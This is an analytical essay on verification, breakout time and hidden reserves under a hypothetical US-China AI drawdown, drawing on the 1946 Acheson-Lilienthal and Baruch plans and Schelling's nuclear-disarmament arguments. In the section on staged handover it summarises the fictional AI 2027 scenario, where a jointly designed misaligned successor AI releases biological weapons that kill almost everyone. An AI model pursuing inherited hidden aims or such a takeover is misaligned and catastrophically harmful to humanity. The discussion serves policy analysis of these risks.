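# Breakout and Reconstitution When Rival Powers Wind Down Their National AI

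## What remains when two powers wind down their national AI

A drawdown of national AI is an agreed reduction in what a country's AI can do. Two rival powers, in practice the United States and China, would run fewer chips, shrink or stop the training of new models, withdraw models already in use or restrict research, and each would let the other check its compliance. Most people who propose such agreements fear one of two things. One is that a race will produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, before anyone knows how to control it. The other is that the first state to build it could dominate its rival, and that the rival might go to war to prevent this.

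No state has yet drawn down its AI. The nearest precedents come from nuclear arms control, where a state that dismantles its weapons still knows how to make them. After an AI drawdown, each side would still have chips, stored copies of its models and the people who built them. This retained capability could make the agreement fragile, because either side could use it to cheat. It could also stabilize the agreement, because each side would know that the other could rebuild and that cheating would therefore gain it little.

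### Where the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talks on AI but not to reduce AI capability. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The AI item in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists only those two measures. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

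Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that American labs had to keep their lead (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump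 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Proposals go well beyond this diplomacy. According to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the request. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario Rodriguez and Cox have presented in a video, goes further and depicts a verified deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence until 2040.

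### A handover in stages

A state that switches off its best AI loses the benefits its economy and armed forces got from it. A staged handover is meant to reduce that loss. The two powers first build a joint successor, an AI system that they jointly design and control. Each then retires part of its national systems and moves the work to the successor, and inspectors confirm that both parts are gone before the next step begins. If one side stops, the other stops too, so in principle neither has given up more than its rival.

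The best-known illustration is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent, and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down to make its models safer. Both endings include a deal that produces a co-designed successor named Consensus-1. The deal comes in July 2028 in the slowdown ending and in 2029, after a frightening military build-up, in the race ending.

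In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the two national AIs, by then superintelligent, design a system whose first aim is to enforce the treaty, and no later order or retraining can displace that aim. They also design chips that can run only that system. Factories switch to making these chips, and each country gradually refits its data centres with them, on a schedule that has both finish at about the same time. A side note suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that fairly early on either country would have much to lose by defecting.

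In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues also consider what happens if one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete. The defector must then fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs treaty-compliant AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden data centres do not help it for long, because once most of a country's infrastructure runs the successor, the successor will look for them. In this scenario, the two sides therefore need to find only a supermajority of the chips.

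This design is clever, but it has a large flaw, because it replaces the need to trust the other side with a need for both sides to trust the successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that nobody could build such a system today. They expect it to become easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence, that is, make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In their race ending, nobody has managed this. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of its two misaligned predecessors, and in mid-2030 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

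The scheme is also weakest at the start. A defector at 5% completion gives up about a twentieth of its strength, and putting the most valuable chips first improves on that only somewhat. So early on, the agreement depends on what each side still holds and what the other side knows about it. A government handing its economy to an untested system also has an innocent reason to hold a large reserve, since the system might fail, but it could use the same reserve to cheat.

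### Chips, weights and people

Compute means the chips, data centres and electrical power that train and run AI models. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. *AI 2027* puts the training run for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP.

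Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two. An H100 carries out roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so a thousand of them could in theory do GPT-4's arithmetic in 2×10^7 seconds, or about 230 days, and ten thousand could do it in about 23 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

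Those numbers give a rough idea of how large a hidden remainder would need to be. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the price of eight H100-equivalents at $200,000 to $300,000 and the power draw of one H100 at about that of a home. A thousand-chip cluster would therefore cost about $25 million to $38 million, which any major government could afford, and use about as much electricity as a thousand homes. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks inspectors could probably find the big data centres, which companies tend to advertise, but that smaller ones are much harder to find.

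Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a large training run, but copying them takes almost no compute. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deleted every model it had in service but kept one copy in a safe could restore that model without training it again, though it would still need chips to run it.

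Whether a dangerous model already exists changes what an agreement has to forbid. Scher argues that until someone trains a dangerous model, a treaty can ban large training runs and still let people run existing models. After that, the treaty also has to restrict running models, since a cheat may only need to run the dangerous one.

People are the hardest of the three to inventory. They carry the code and the data, and they know which training methods work, which fail, and how to keep ten thousand chips busy at once. AI progress comes partly from more chips and partly from better algorithms, and Scher argues that if a ban covered only one, progress would continue through the other. A fixed stock of hidden chips would therefore grow more dangerous every year that researchers kept finding better methods. For this reason, the treaty he and his colleagues drafted also bans AI research, though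 he admits that verifying such a ban looks hard.

Reconstitution means using these leftovers to rebuild a capability the state had given up or destroyed. It need not be a violation. A state might do it openly after a treaty has lapsed, or because the joint successor broke down. Breakout is a move from the agreed limits to a capability that gives a decisive advantage. In a secret breakout, the state hides a covert project from inspectors for as long as possible. In an open breakout, it renounces the limits or openly ignores them, and relies on speed. Breakout time is the time the state needs to get from its permitted level to the dangerous one. The response window is the time its rival has to detect the move and answer it before the lead becomes decisive.

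### Does a small remainder decide everything?

Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, argued that disarmament can be least stable when it is nearly complete, and the same reasoning applies to AI. If each side declares a million chips and one side hides another ten thousand, the cheater has a negligible 1% advantage. If the agreement allows each side only ten thousand chips, the same hidden stock gives the cheater twice as many as its rival. If it allows only a thousand, the cheater has eleven times as many.

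On this view, deep cuts make cheating more rewarding and harder to spot, since the forbidden activity is now small. Both sides can see this, so each has a reason to hide something as a precaution. AI may make matters worse because it can speed up the research that improves it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American system multiplies the pace of AI research by 200, so a one-month lead is worth nearly seventeen years of unaided human work. That figure is fictional, but the possibility of AI speeding up its own development is a serious concern.

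Opponents reply that a head start is not enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose both sides would take twelve months to rebuild. If one begins in secret and the other notices after two months and starts its own effort, the cheat gets a two-month lead, after which it faces an alarmed and rearmed enemy. A government that expects this has little reason to cheat. Nuclear theorists used the term "virtual arsenal" for this kind of deterrent, which is the known ability to build weapons quickly without having any assembled. If the opponents are right, negotiators should try to make each side's ability to rebuild visible and roughly equal, and worry less about eliminating it.

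Both arguments are sound within limits, and a small change to the example determines which one applies. If the cheat has hidden enough chips to finish in four months and everything else stays the same, the rival still notices at two months and still needs twelve more, so the cheat finishes ten months ahead. Relying on the ability to rebuild also undermines crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by moving first. If a crisis makes war look likely, each side may hurry to rebuild before the other does, and the side that starts first comes out ahead.

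The small-remainder argument also has a gap. A state with eleven thousand chips has eleven times as many as a state with a thousand, but eleven thousand may still be very few, and the state with fewer chips is not helpless if its nuclear arsenal is intact. Whether the ratio matters depends on what the larger stock can do.

### Five questions

The dispute comes down to facts that differ from one case to the next, and five questions bring them out.

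1. What does each side keep?
2. Who can see it?
3. How fast can a state rebuild from it?
4. How fast can a rival answer?
5. What is a lead of that length worth?

The last four translate into lengths of time. Let *b* be the breakout time and *w* the further time for which the cheat must stay ahead before its lead becomes decisive. The response window is then *b* + *w*. If the rival takes *d* to detect the breakout and *a* to answer it, the answer arrives in time when

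*d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*.

What each side keeps partly determines all four. A hidden stock of chips shortens *b* for the side that has it but does not shorten the other side's *a*, which is why small remainders are a problem. If both sides openly hold the same things and the rival would also respond by rebuilding, *a* and *b* are equal and cancel out. The condition becomes *d* ≤ *w*, meaning the rival must notice the breakout before the cheat's lead is long enough to be decisive. The depth of the cuts then has no direct effect, though it may still change how easily inspectors detect a breakout and how much a short lead is worth. If the rival would instead respond with sanctions or sabotage, deeper cuts give it more time, because they lengthen the cheat's *b* but not the rival's *a*.

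Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities for AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as open research questions how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of model capability from various starting points. They also judge that if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage, the situation stays stable only if rivals can see a great deal of each other's projects and can sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they might not if it came to need far fewer.

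## The 1946 plans to put atomic energy under an international authority

The officials who first tried to bring the atomic bomb under international control had to estimate the same quantities. In early 1946, only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union was rushing to build one, and the United Nations had just created a commission to keep atomic energy peaceful. The plan the United States presented to the commission is the closest historical case of a state offering to hand a dangerous national capability to a joint body. It never took effect, so it is better evidence about why such a handover is hard to negotiate than about whether one would last.

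### Taking the dangerous work out of national hands

Five consultants to the State Department worked out the design for the international authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Historians usually call the report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee the consultants reported to, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

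The consultants first considered a treaty that would outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance, and unanimously rejected it. A reactor runs in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also fall behind the engineers they were watching, since they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments that suspected one another would have a strong reason to start secret programmes.

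The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from governments. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, as it stood or after small alterations, any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every enrichment plant and plutonium reactor, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

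Countries could keep the safe activities, some under licence from the Authority. These included medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first mix with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues thought a state that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

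This arrangement would have made violations easy to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed.

But the line between safe and dangerous was less reliable than the consultants believed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing in the sense the consultants intended is not technically possible. The consultants did expect the line to move, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would know when to redraw it.

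### What if a host seizes a plant?

The Authority's plants would have to stand in some country's territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army, so it relies on geography and time instead.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". A state that seized those on its own soil would then gain no monopoly, because other countries would have similar plants. The seizure would also give other countries an unmistakable warning, and the report estimated that the state would still need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. To protect that interval, the report recommended keeping stocks of bomb-grade material small and designing the plants so that nobody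 could convert them quickly.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, was less reassuring. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, whereas one that seized an Authority plant might do it in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch was estimating the time to a first bomb and the consultants the time to a useful arsenal, so the two estimates do not conflict. But the drawback of the design, by his estimates, is that a joint plant cuts its host's breakout time from years to months. Negotiators later used breakout time as the yardstick for setting limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

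### Who gives up what first

Baruch kept the Authority and the geographical balance, but changed two things that mattered to Moscow. He insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. And while the consultants had left negotiators to decide when American disarmament would begin, Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

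Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which was probably the less important of the two issues. His critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty and the system collapsed, the others would be free to act regardless of the Security Council's rules.

The order of steps in the plan was a problem. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, which the United States would not have had to match at that stage. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that the United States would use a list of its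 mines and laboratories to choose targets, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, putting disarmament first. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, his treaty would have bound its signatories not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and to destroy all stocks within three months. It left punishment of violators to each country's own laws and kept the veto.

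This would have exposed the United States. It was demobilizing its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it regarded the bomb as its deterrent, according to the US Energy Department's history *International Control* (OSTI). It would have had no reliable way to learn whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past) reports that Gromyko answered that Washington greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace. In November, Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system.

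Under either plan, the United States would have kept most of what it needed to rebuild. Barnard and colleagues listed its assets as bombs, production plants, raw materials, theoretical knowledge, and a large group of people with experience that could be gained only by making atomic weapons. They pointed out that some plants would always be on American soil during the handover, so the United States would be well placed if the plan collapsed.

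Gromyko's treaty would have eliminated the bombs, and the United States had fewer than 20 even in 1947. But it would not have controlled raw materials or research, so the Americans would presumably have kept the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made their uranium-235 and plutonium, and the people who ran them. They would have had the shortest breakout time in the world, so Moscow was proposing a disarmament that the Americans could have reversed much faster than the Soviet Union could have caught up.

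The two sides' concessions also differed in how easily they could be undone. A country that destroys its bombs can make more if it still has the plants and the people, but one that has shown foreigners where its uranium lies cannot take that information back. The United States would have given away secrets too, and Acheson's committee reckoned that the first disclosures might save a capable country as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need. That was a smaller loss, because the committee expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

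The order of steps was not the only reason for the failure. Stalin had begun a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of 1946, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan could not be adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

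Governments eventually settled for an arrangement much closer to the one the consultants had rejected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and relies on inspectors. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the later treaty.

### When does spreading the plants deter seizure?

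The consultants' design meets the condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, when two equal hosts start from the same position. A seizure is obvious at once, so the detection time *d* is about zero. If the rival has an identical plant and responds by seizing it, its answer time *a* equals the breakout time *b*, and the two cancel out. That leaves 0 ≤ *w*, which always holds because *w*, the lead a seizer needs, cannot be negative.

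Secret preparation undermines this. Suppose a state trains bomb crews and builds workshops before it seizes the plant, saving *s* months. Its breakout time falls to *b* − *s* while its rival still needs *b* to respond, so the condition becomes *s* ≤ *w*. If the unprepared rival needs twelve months and the prepared state needs five, the prepared state alone has bombs for seven months. Whether that is long enough depends on how many it can make, and Baruch doubted that anyone would start a war with only one. A rival can protect itself by preparing too, but then every host has a reason to prepare in secret, which the Authority was meant to end.

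The design also depends on the rival's plant surviving. A reactor is large and its location is known, so a state could seize the plant on its own territory, bomb the other side's on the same day, and have a monopoly. Two identical plants are also not equal if one country's nationals hold all the skilled jobs, and in the first years those would mostly have been held by Americans.

Spreading the plants also becomes more dangerous as the number of hosts grows. If the Authority put plants in ten countries, ten governments would be about a year from a bomb, and most of them would otherwise have been several years away. If one seized its plant, the other nine would have good reason to seize theirs, and nobody could tell a defensive seizure from an aggressive one. States with no plant would have to hope that somebody else responded. Spreading the plants is therefore a reasonable way to reassure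 two or three powers that would soon have such plants anyway, but it mainly gives any other host a base for breakout.

### Seizing a joint successor

Applying the consultants' argument to AI is an inference. Suppose the United States and China have a joint successor to their national AI that runs in data centres in both countries, and either government can send soldiers into those on its own soil.

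The joint body would first need to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. It might reserve for itself large training runs, the manufacture of advanced chips and research on better training methods, and let anyone run small, older models. The consultants could make this separation because uranium was the only practical route to a bomb. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are scarce, somewhat as uranium was. But they have many ordinary uses, and a given capability needs fewer of them as algorithms improve, so controlling AI through chips is becoming harder.

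Expelling the joint staff from a data centre would give other countries as clear a warning as seizing a plant under the 1946 plans, since a government would struggle to explain it away. But the 1946 plans allowed for a year between a seizure and a bomb because making plutonium was slow, and a data centre has no equivalent delay. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents at full theoretical speed could repeat GPT-4's training run in a little over two days, and complete one fifty times larger in under four months. If the government already had the weights of a strong model, it would need no training run and could have the model working within hours.

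Designers could try to regain that time with locks. The chips in *AI 2027* that can run only the treaty's own system serve the same purpose as denatured fuel, and they delay a breakout only for as long as a skilled team needs to defeat them. The consultants' estimate would still hold if that took a year, but a lock that could be defeated in a week would be nearly useless. The history of denaturing is a reason to doubt such locks, because able scientists classed a whole category of activities as safe on the basis of a technical barrier that did not exist.

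Secret preparation would also be much easier than in 1946, when a government that wanted a head start needed workshops and trained crews. With AI, it would need a hidden copy of its old national model and some tested software for breaking the locks, which together would fit on a few portable drives. So *s* could be nearly as large as *b*, and the condition *s* ≤ *w* would then mean that an unprepared rival is safe only if it can get its own half of the chips working before the seizer's lead becomes decisive. Such a lead is a concern because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

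Protection against seizure would therefore depend mostly on how the facilities are divided among countries. If each power physically controlled an equal half, neither would gain as much by seizing its own. A third country that hosted a large share would acquire a capability it had never had, and either power might be tempted to take it over. AI 2040's Plan A instead treats data centres sited abroad as hostages. Unlike a reactor, the joint successor might also refuse to work for whoever seized it, but that helps only if both sides were right to trust it.

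The quarrel over the order of steps would also return. The side with the better models would want to retire them last and would ask its rival to declare all its data centres first. The rival could not take that information back, but the leader could retrain any models it had deleted because its researchers would remember how. Negotiators would therefore have to match the two sides' steps by how long each would take to reverse, as well as by size, such as retiring 10% of each country's chips.

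## Schelling's disarmed world and the danger of small numbers

By 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 20,000 nuclear weapons between them, and no authority could account for every one. Either country could sign a disarmament treaty and secretly keep some weapons. Arms controllers therefore began to ask how much a few hidden weapons would matter, and concluded that it depends mostly on how many weapons the other side still has.

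### Wiesner's curve

In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal Daedalus, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised President Eisenhower on science, examined how far two rivals could safely cut their missiles. If inspectors might miss fifty missiles, each side needs a legal force that fifty extra enemy missiles could not wipe out. Better inspection reduces the number a cheat can hide, so both sides can safely keep fewer. The inspection needed therefore rises as arms fall, and is greatest under a total ban. Arms controllers later graphed this relation and called it the Wiesner curve.

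Part of the reason for the curve is statistical. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors can search a sample of sites, because finding one or two hidden missiles is enough to expose the cheating. Suppose they have a 1% chance of finding any given missile. If a state has hidden 200, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If it has hidden ten, the chance is just under 10%. So sampling usually misses the small stocks that matter only under very deep cuts.

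In 1960, Wiesner reported an estimate that physical measurements of past production would leave between 50 and 500 large weapons unaccounted for. He therefore suggested that each side first keep 100 to 400 large weapons on protected launchers, then cut further as it gained confidence in the inspectors. He calculated that if each side had 200 missiles in concrete silos, an attacker would need 1,000 to have a 90% chance of leaving its victim with only ten. Inspectors would easily notice a build-up of that size. He warned that such calculations depended heavily on guesses about missile accuracy.

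By the same logic, countries with large arsenals can tolerate very poor inspection. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written when the two arsenals were near their peak, discusses a proposal to stop making bomb material. Under the proposal, inspection was adequate if it would probably catch a violation larger than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. A country could therefore hide 1% a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Cheating on that scale might not have mattered much next to tens of thousands of warheads, though Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, doubted that any president could defend the standard in public. In a world with no nuclear weapons, one year of such cheating would create a larger arsenal than any country except the United States and Russia has today.

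Wiesner did expect disarmament to make inspection easier in one way, because disarmed countries would have fewer military secrets and so less reason to obstruct inspectors. But the Stimson Center (1997), a Washington research institute, concluded that no system could confirm that every state had given up all its weapons, and that governments would have to make a political judgement about how much risk to accept.

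### Ten hidden warheads

If the United States or Russia had hidden ten warheads under the New START treaty, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, it would have had 1,560, an advantage of 0.6%. The extra ten could have destroyed a few more targets, but the cheating would have gained nothing because the rival's submarines at sea would have survived, and they alone carried enough warheads to ruin the attacker.

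Now suppose the treaty allows fifty warheads each, the rival keeps all of its fifty in separate silos at known places, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it nine times out of ten. An honest state that attacked would use up its fifty warheads, leave the rival about five, and have none left to threaten with. A cheat with ten extra warheads could do the same and still have ten in reserve. That is a real advantage, though the rival's five remaining warheads could do terrible damage to the cheat's cities. If the rival had put ten of its fifty on a submarine at sea, about fourteen would survive, and the extra ten would do the attacker little good.

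If the treaty allows no nuclear weapons, a country that cheats has the only ones in the world. Its rival cannot retaliate in kind, wherever it has based its forces, and three hidden warheads would give the cheating country the same monopoly as ten.

The ratio between the two arsenals is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether the hidden weapons could take away the rival's ability to hit back. A rival with no weapons has no such ability, while a rival with fifty may have it, depending on how well it protects them. Missile defences can raise the number of warheads below which arsenals become dangerous, because they might stop the few that survive an attack. *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) cites an estimate by George Lewis that cuts below about 500 warheads for each of the largest powers would be unstable unless states limited their defences.

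Small arsenals are not dangerous in themselves. Forsyth, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, points out that most nuclear states have chosen to keep their arsenals small, and that seven of them together had only about 1,000 weapons. That is good evidence that a hundred or so weapons can deter, but weaker evidence about arsenals that two rivals cut to that size under inspection. A state with few weapons protects them partly by hiding their locations, which inspectors would need to know. The inspection that Wiesner's curve requires can therefore make the remaining weapons easier to attack.

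### A world of mobilization schedules

Schelling had thought about the step from a few weapons to none since the early 1960s. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), he argued that countries could still rearm after giving up their weapons, so each would have to consider what the others could build. He thought a disarmed world would be stable only if no country could get a decisive lead by starting to rearm first, and he wanted people who designed disarmament schemes to plan for this.

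Schelling (2009) returned to the subject after Henry Kissinger and three other senior American statesmen had called for a world without nuclear weapons and President Obama had endorsed the goal. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, he complained that nobody had explained why such a world would be safer than one with a few nuclear weapons.

Schelling's argument starts with what it means to have the bomb. In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device, he asked whether India "had" the bomb. He thought people who asked that question wanted to know whether India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make a weapon, and hardly cared whether a finished one was in storage. He compared it to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It does not really have one, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The useful answer about the bomb is a schedule of how many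 weapons a government could produce and by when.

On this definition, every former nuclear power would still have the bomb after disarming, but would need time to produce one. The United States took about five years to make its first two weapons. India, having already made some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. Even in 1940, when nobody had built a bomb, the United States was able to create the industry to make one. Schelling concluded that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible if it means a world in which nobody could mobilize to make them.

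Schelling noted that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or at the bottom of a well if the owner wanted to block the radiation, and that only a whistle-blower was likely to reveal it. He thought a responsible government would make sure it had such material available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. In this argument, caution is enough to make governments hedge, even if none of them wants a nuclear monopoly.

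Then a major war breaks out or looks likely. Each government expects its enemies to start making bombs, so it starts too, either secretly or as conspicuously as possible. Schelling gave three guesses about what the first to succeed would do, any of which it could call self-defence. It might bomb the enemy's rearmament sites while continuing to build and demanding surrender. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let inspectors or saboteurs in to dismantle those sites. Or it might try to kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender at the same time.

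He also described a way out, in which both sides could agree to rearm together up to a "minimum deterrent", a force just large enough to make an attack on its owner suicidal. Inspectors would switch from checking for any weapons to checking that neither side exceeded that limit. Schelling said only that this "might, just might" work. The difficulty is that the side that was ahead would have the least reason to sign, and both would have to negotiate during a crisis.

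Governments could improve the odds by agreeing on the procedure beforehand. Wiesner proposed something close to this in 1960, suggesting that states first put surplus weapons in internationally supervised depots, from which they could take them back if later stages of the agreement failed. But Schelling disliked such depots because he thought storing warheads together, away from their missiles, would give an enemy more ways to disable them.

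### Why the first to rearm might strike

The incentive to strike first is the most dangerous part of Schelling's world, and it changes the condition for a timely answer. When both sides rebuild at the same speed, that condition is *d* ≤ *w*. This assumes the cheat cannot interfere with the rival's rebuilding, but in Schelling's world the cheat can use its first bombs to stop it.

Suppose the rival has *n* sites where it could make weapons, and the cheat can build *m* bombs a month. After *n*/*m* months, the cheat has a bomb for every site, so the lead it needs, *w*, is at most about *n*/*m* months. If the rival has four sites and the cheat makes two bombs a month, a two-month lead is enough, and a rival that takes three months to notice will be too late to respond. With twenty sites, the cheat would need ten months, and the rival would have its own bombs well before then. A country that wants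 others to trust its disarmament may want to close most of its sites, but doing so would make a first strike against it easier.

A government that detects rearmament may attack at once, even without a nuclear weapon, because conventional aircraft and missiles can destroy a reprocessing plant. The threat of such an attack can discourage cheating, as advocates of strong enforcement hope. But an attack can also start a war with a government that may have been rearming only in response to a false report about its enemy.

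Fear of attack would reinforce itself. A government that thinks its rival is likely to strike may prefer to strike first. The rival can work this out, which makes it more likely to strike and gives the first government more reason to fear it, even if neither wanted a war at the start. Schelling saw the same problem in the outbreak of war in 1914, in a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces. Mobilizing by railway involved the same steps as starting a war, so precautions looked like aggression, and stopping halfway was dangerous.

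Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to live like this permanently, with rebuilding plans ready, targets chosen and drills under way. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He favoured large cuts to the arsenals of 2009, but he thought deterrence between the existing nuclear powers was fairly calm, and that abolishing the last weapons would risk replacing that calm with a race.

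### Could governments hide the material?

Schelling probably made hedging sound too easy. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that much metal takes up about half a litre, so he was right that it would fit in a refrigerator. But a government would want guards and fences to protect it from thieves, and these might attract attention. It would also need engineers who practised turning the metal into a weapon at short notice. A state that had agreed to abolish its weapons would presumably have accepted inspectors with much wider powers than today's, and they would look for these signs.

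The evidence on storage supports Schelling. According to the US National Academies, weapons and nuclear material give few clues to their presence inside a building. Instruments can detect their radiation only within about 100 metres, and shielding easily blocks it. A government could move the material in ordinary vans with no escort, and few people would have to know. Satellites and other remote sensors would probably miss it.

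There is weaker evidence that a government could hide the engineers. Hiding a lump of metal takes few people and no activity, whereas keeping a team in practice takes many people over many years, and any of them might talk. So a government could probably hide the material, but it would have more trouble hiding the ability to use it within days. That makes the hidden stock less useful in a sudden crisis than Schelling's freezer suggests, and it gives a rival more time, provided the rival notices when the team gets to work.

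Bollfrass (2009) argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. This would reassure Britain or Pakistan, but it does little to address the case Wiesner worried about, in which the two biggest rivals are the ones who can cheat.

### Would a few bombs win?

Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, also doubted that a few bombs would give anyone much power. He drew on the work of Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, for example, Union troops burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the war ended only when they had surrounded the Confederate armies. A handful of nuclear weapons is not much use against armies. Bollfrass thought that governments that had agreed to abolish the bomb would already have accepted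 this and arranged a swift conventional response to violations, so they would feel less need to rush.

This is a good answer to the surrender demand. A government with three bombs that threatens a large country must expect that country to fight on with everything it has, and perhaps to have its own bombs in a few months. But the argument does not answer Schelling's first scenario, in which the bombs fall on rearmament sites. Three bombs might destroy three plants even though they cannot defeat an army, and the attacker could then build its fourth and fifth bombs without a rival. Some wartime leaders also might not believe Wilson. If either side's leaders think a few bombs are decisive, both sides have reason to hurry.

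A broader objection to Schelling is that he took today's world and removed only the weapons. On this view, governments that thought war likely enough to need a quick route back to the bomb would have stopped at fifty or a few hundred weapons. They would reach zero only after decades of smaller steps had settled their worst quarrels and built trust, so the crises he imagined would be rare. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, agree that politics has to come first, since nobody can force a nuclear power to disarm. But they criticize abolitionists for rarely explaining how weaker countries could be confident, after disarmament, that stronger ones would not attack them.

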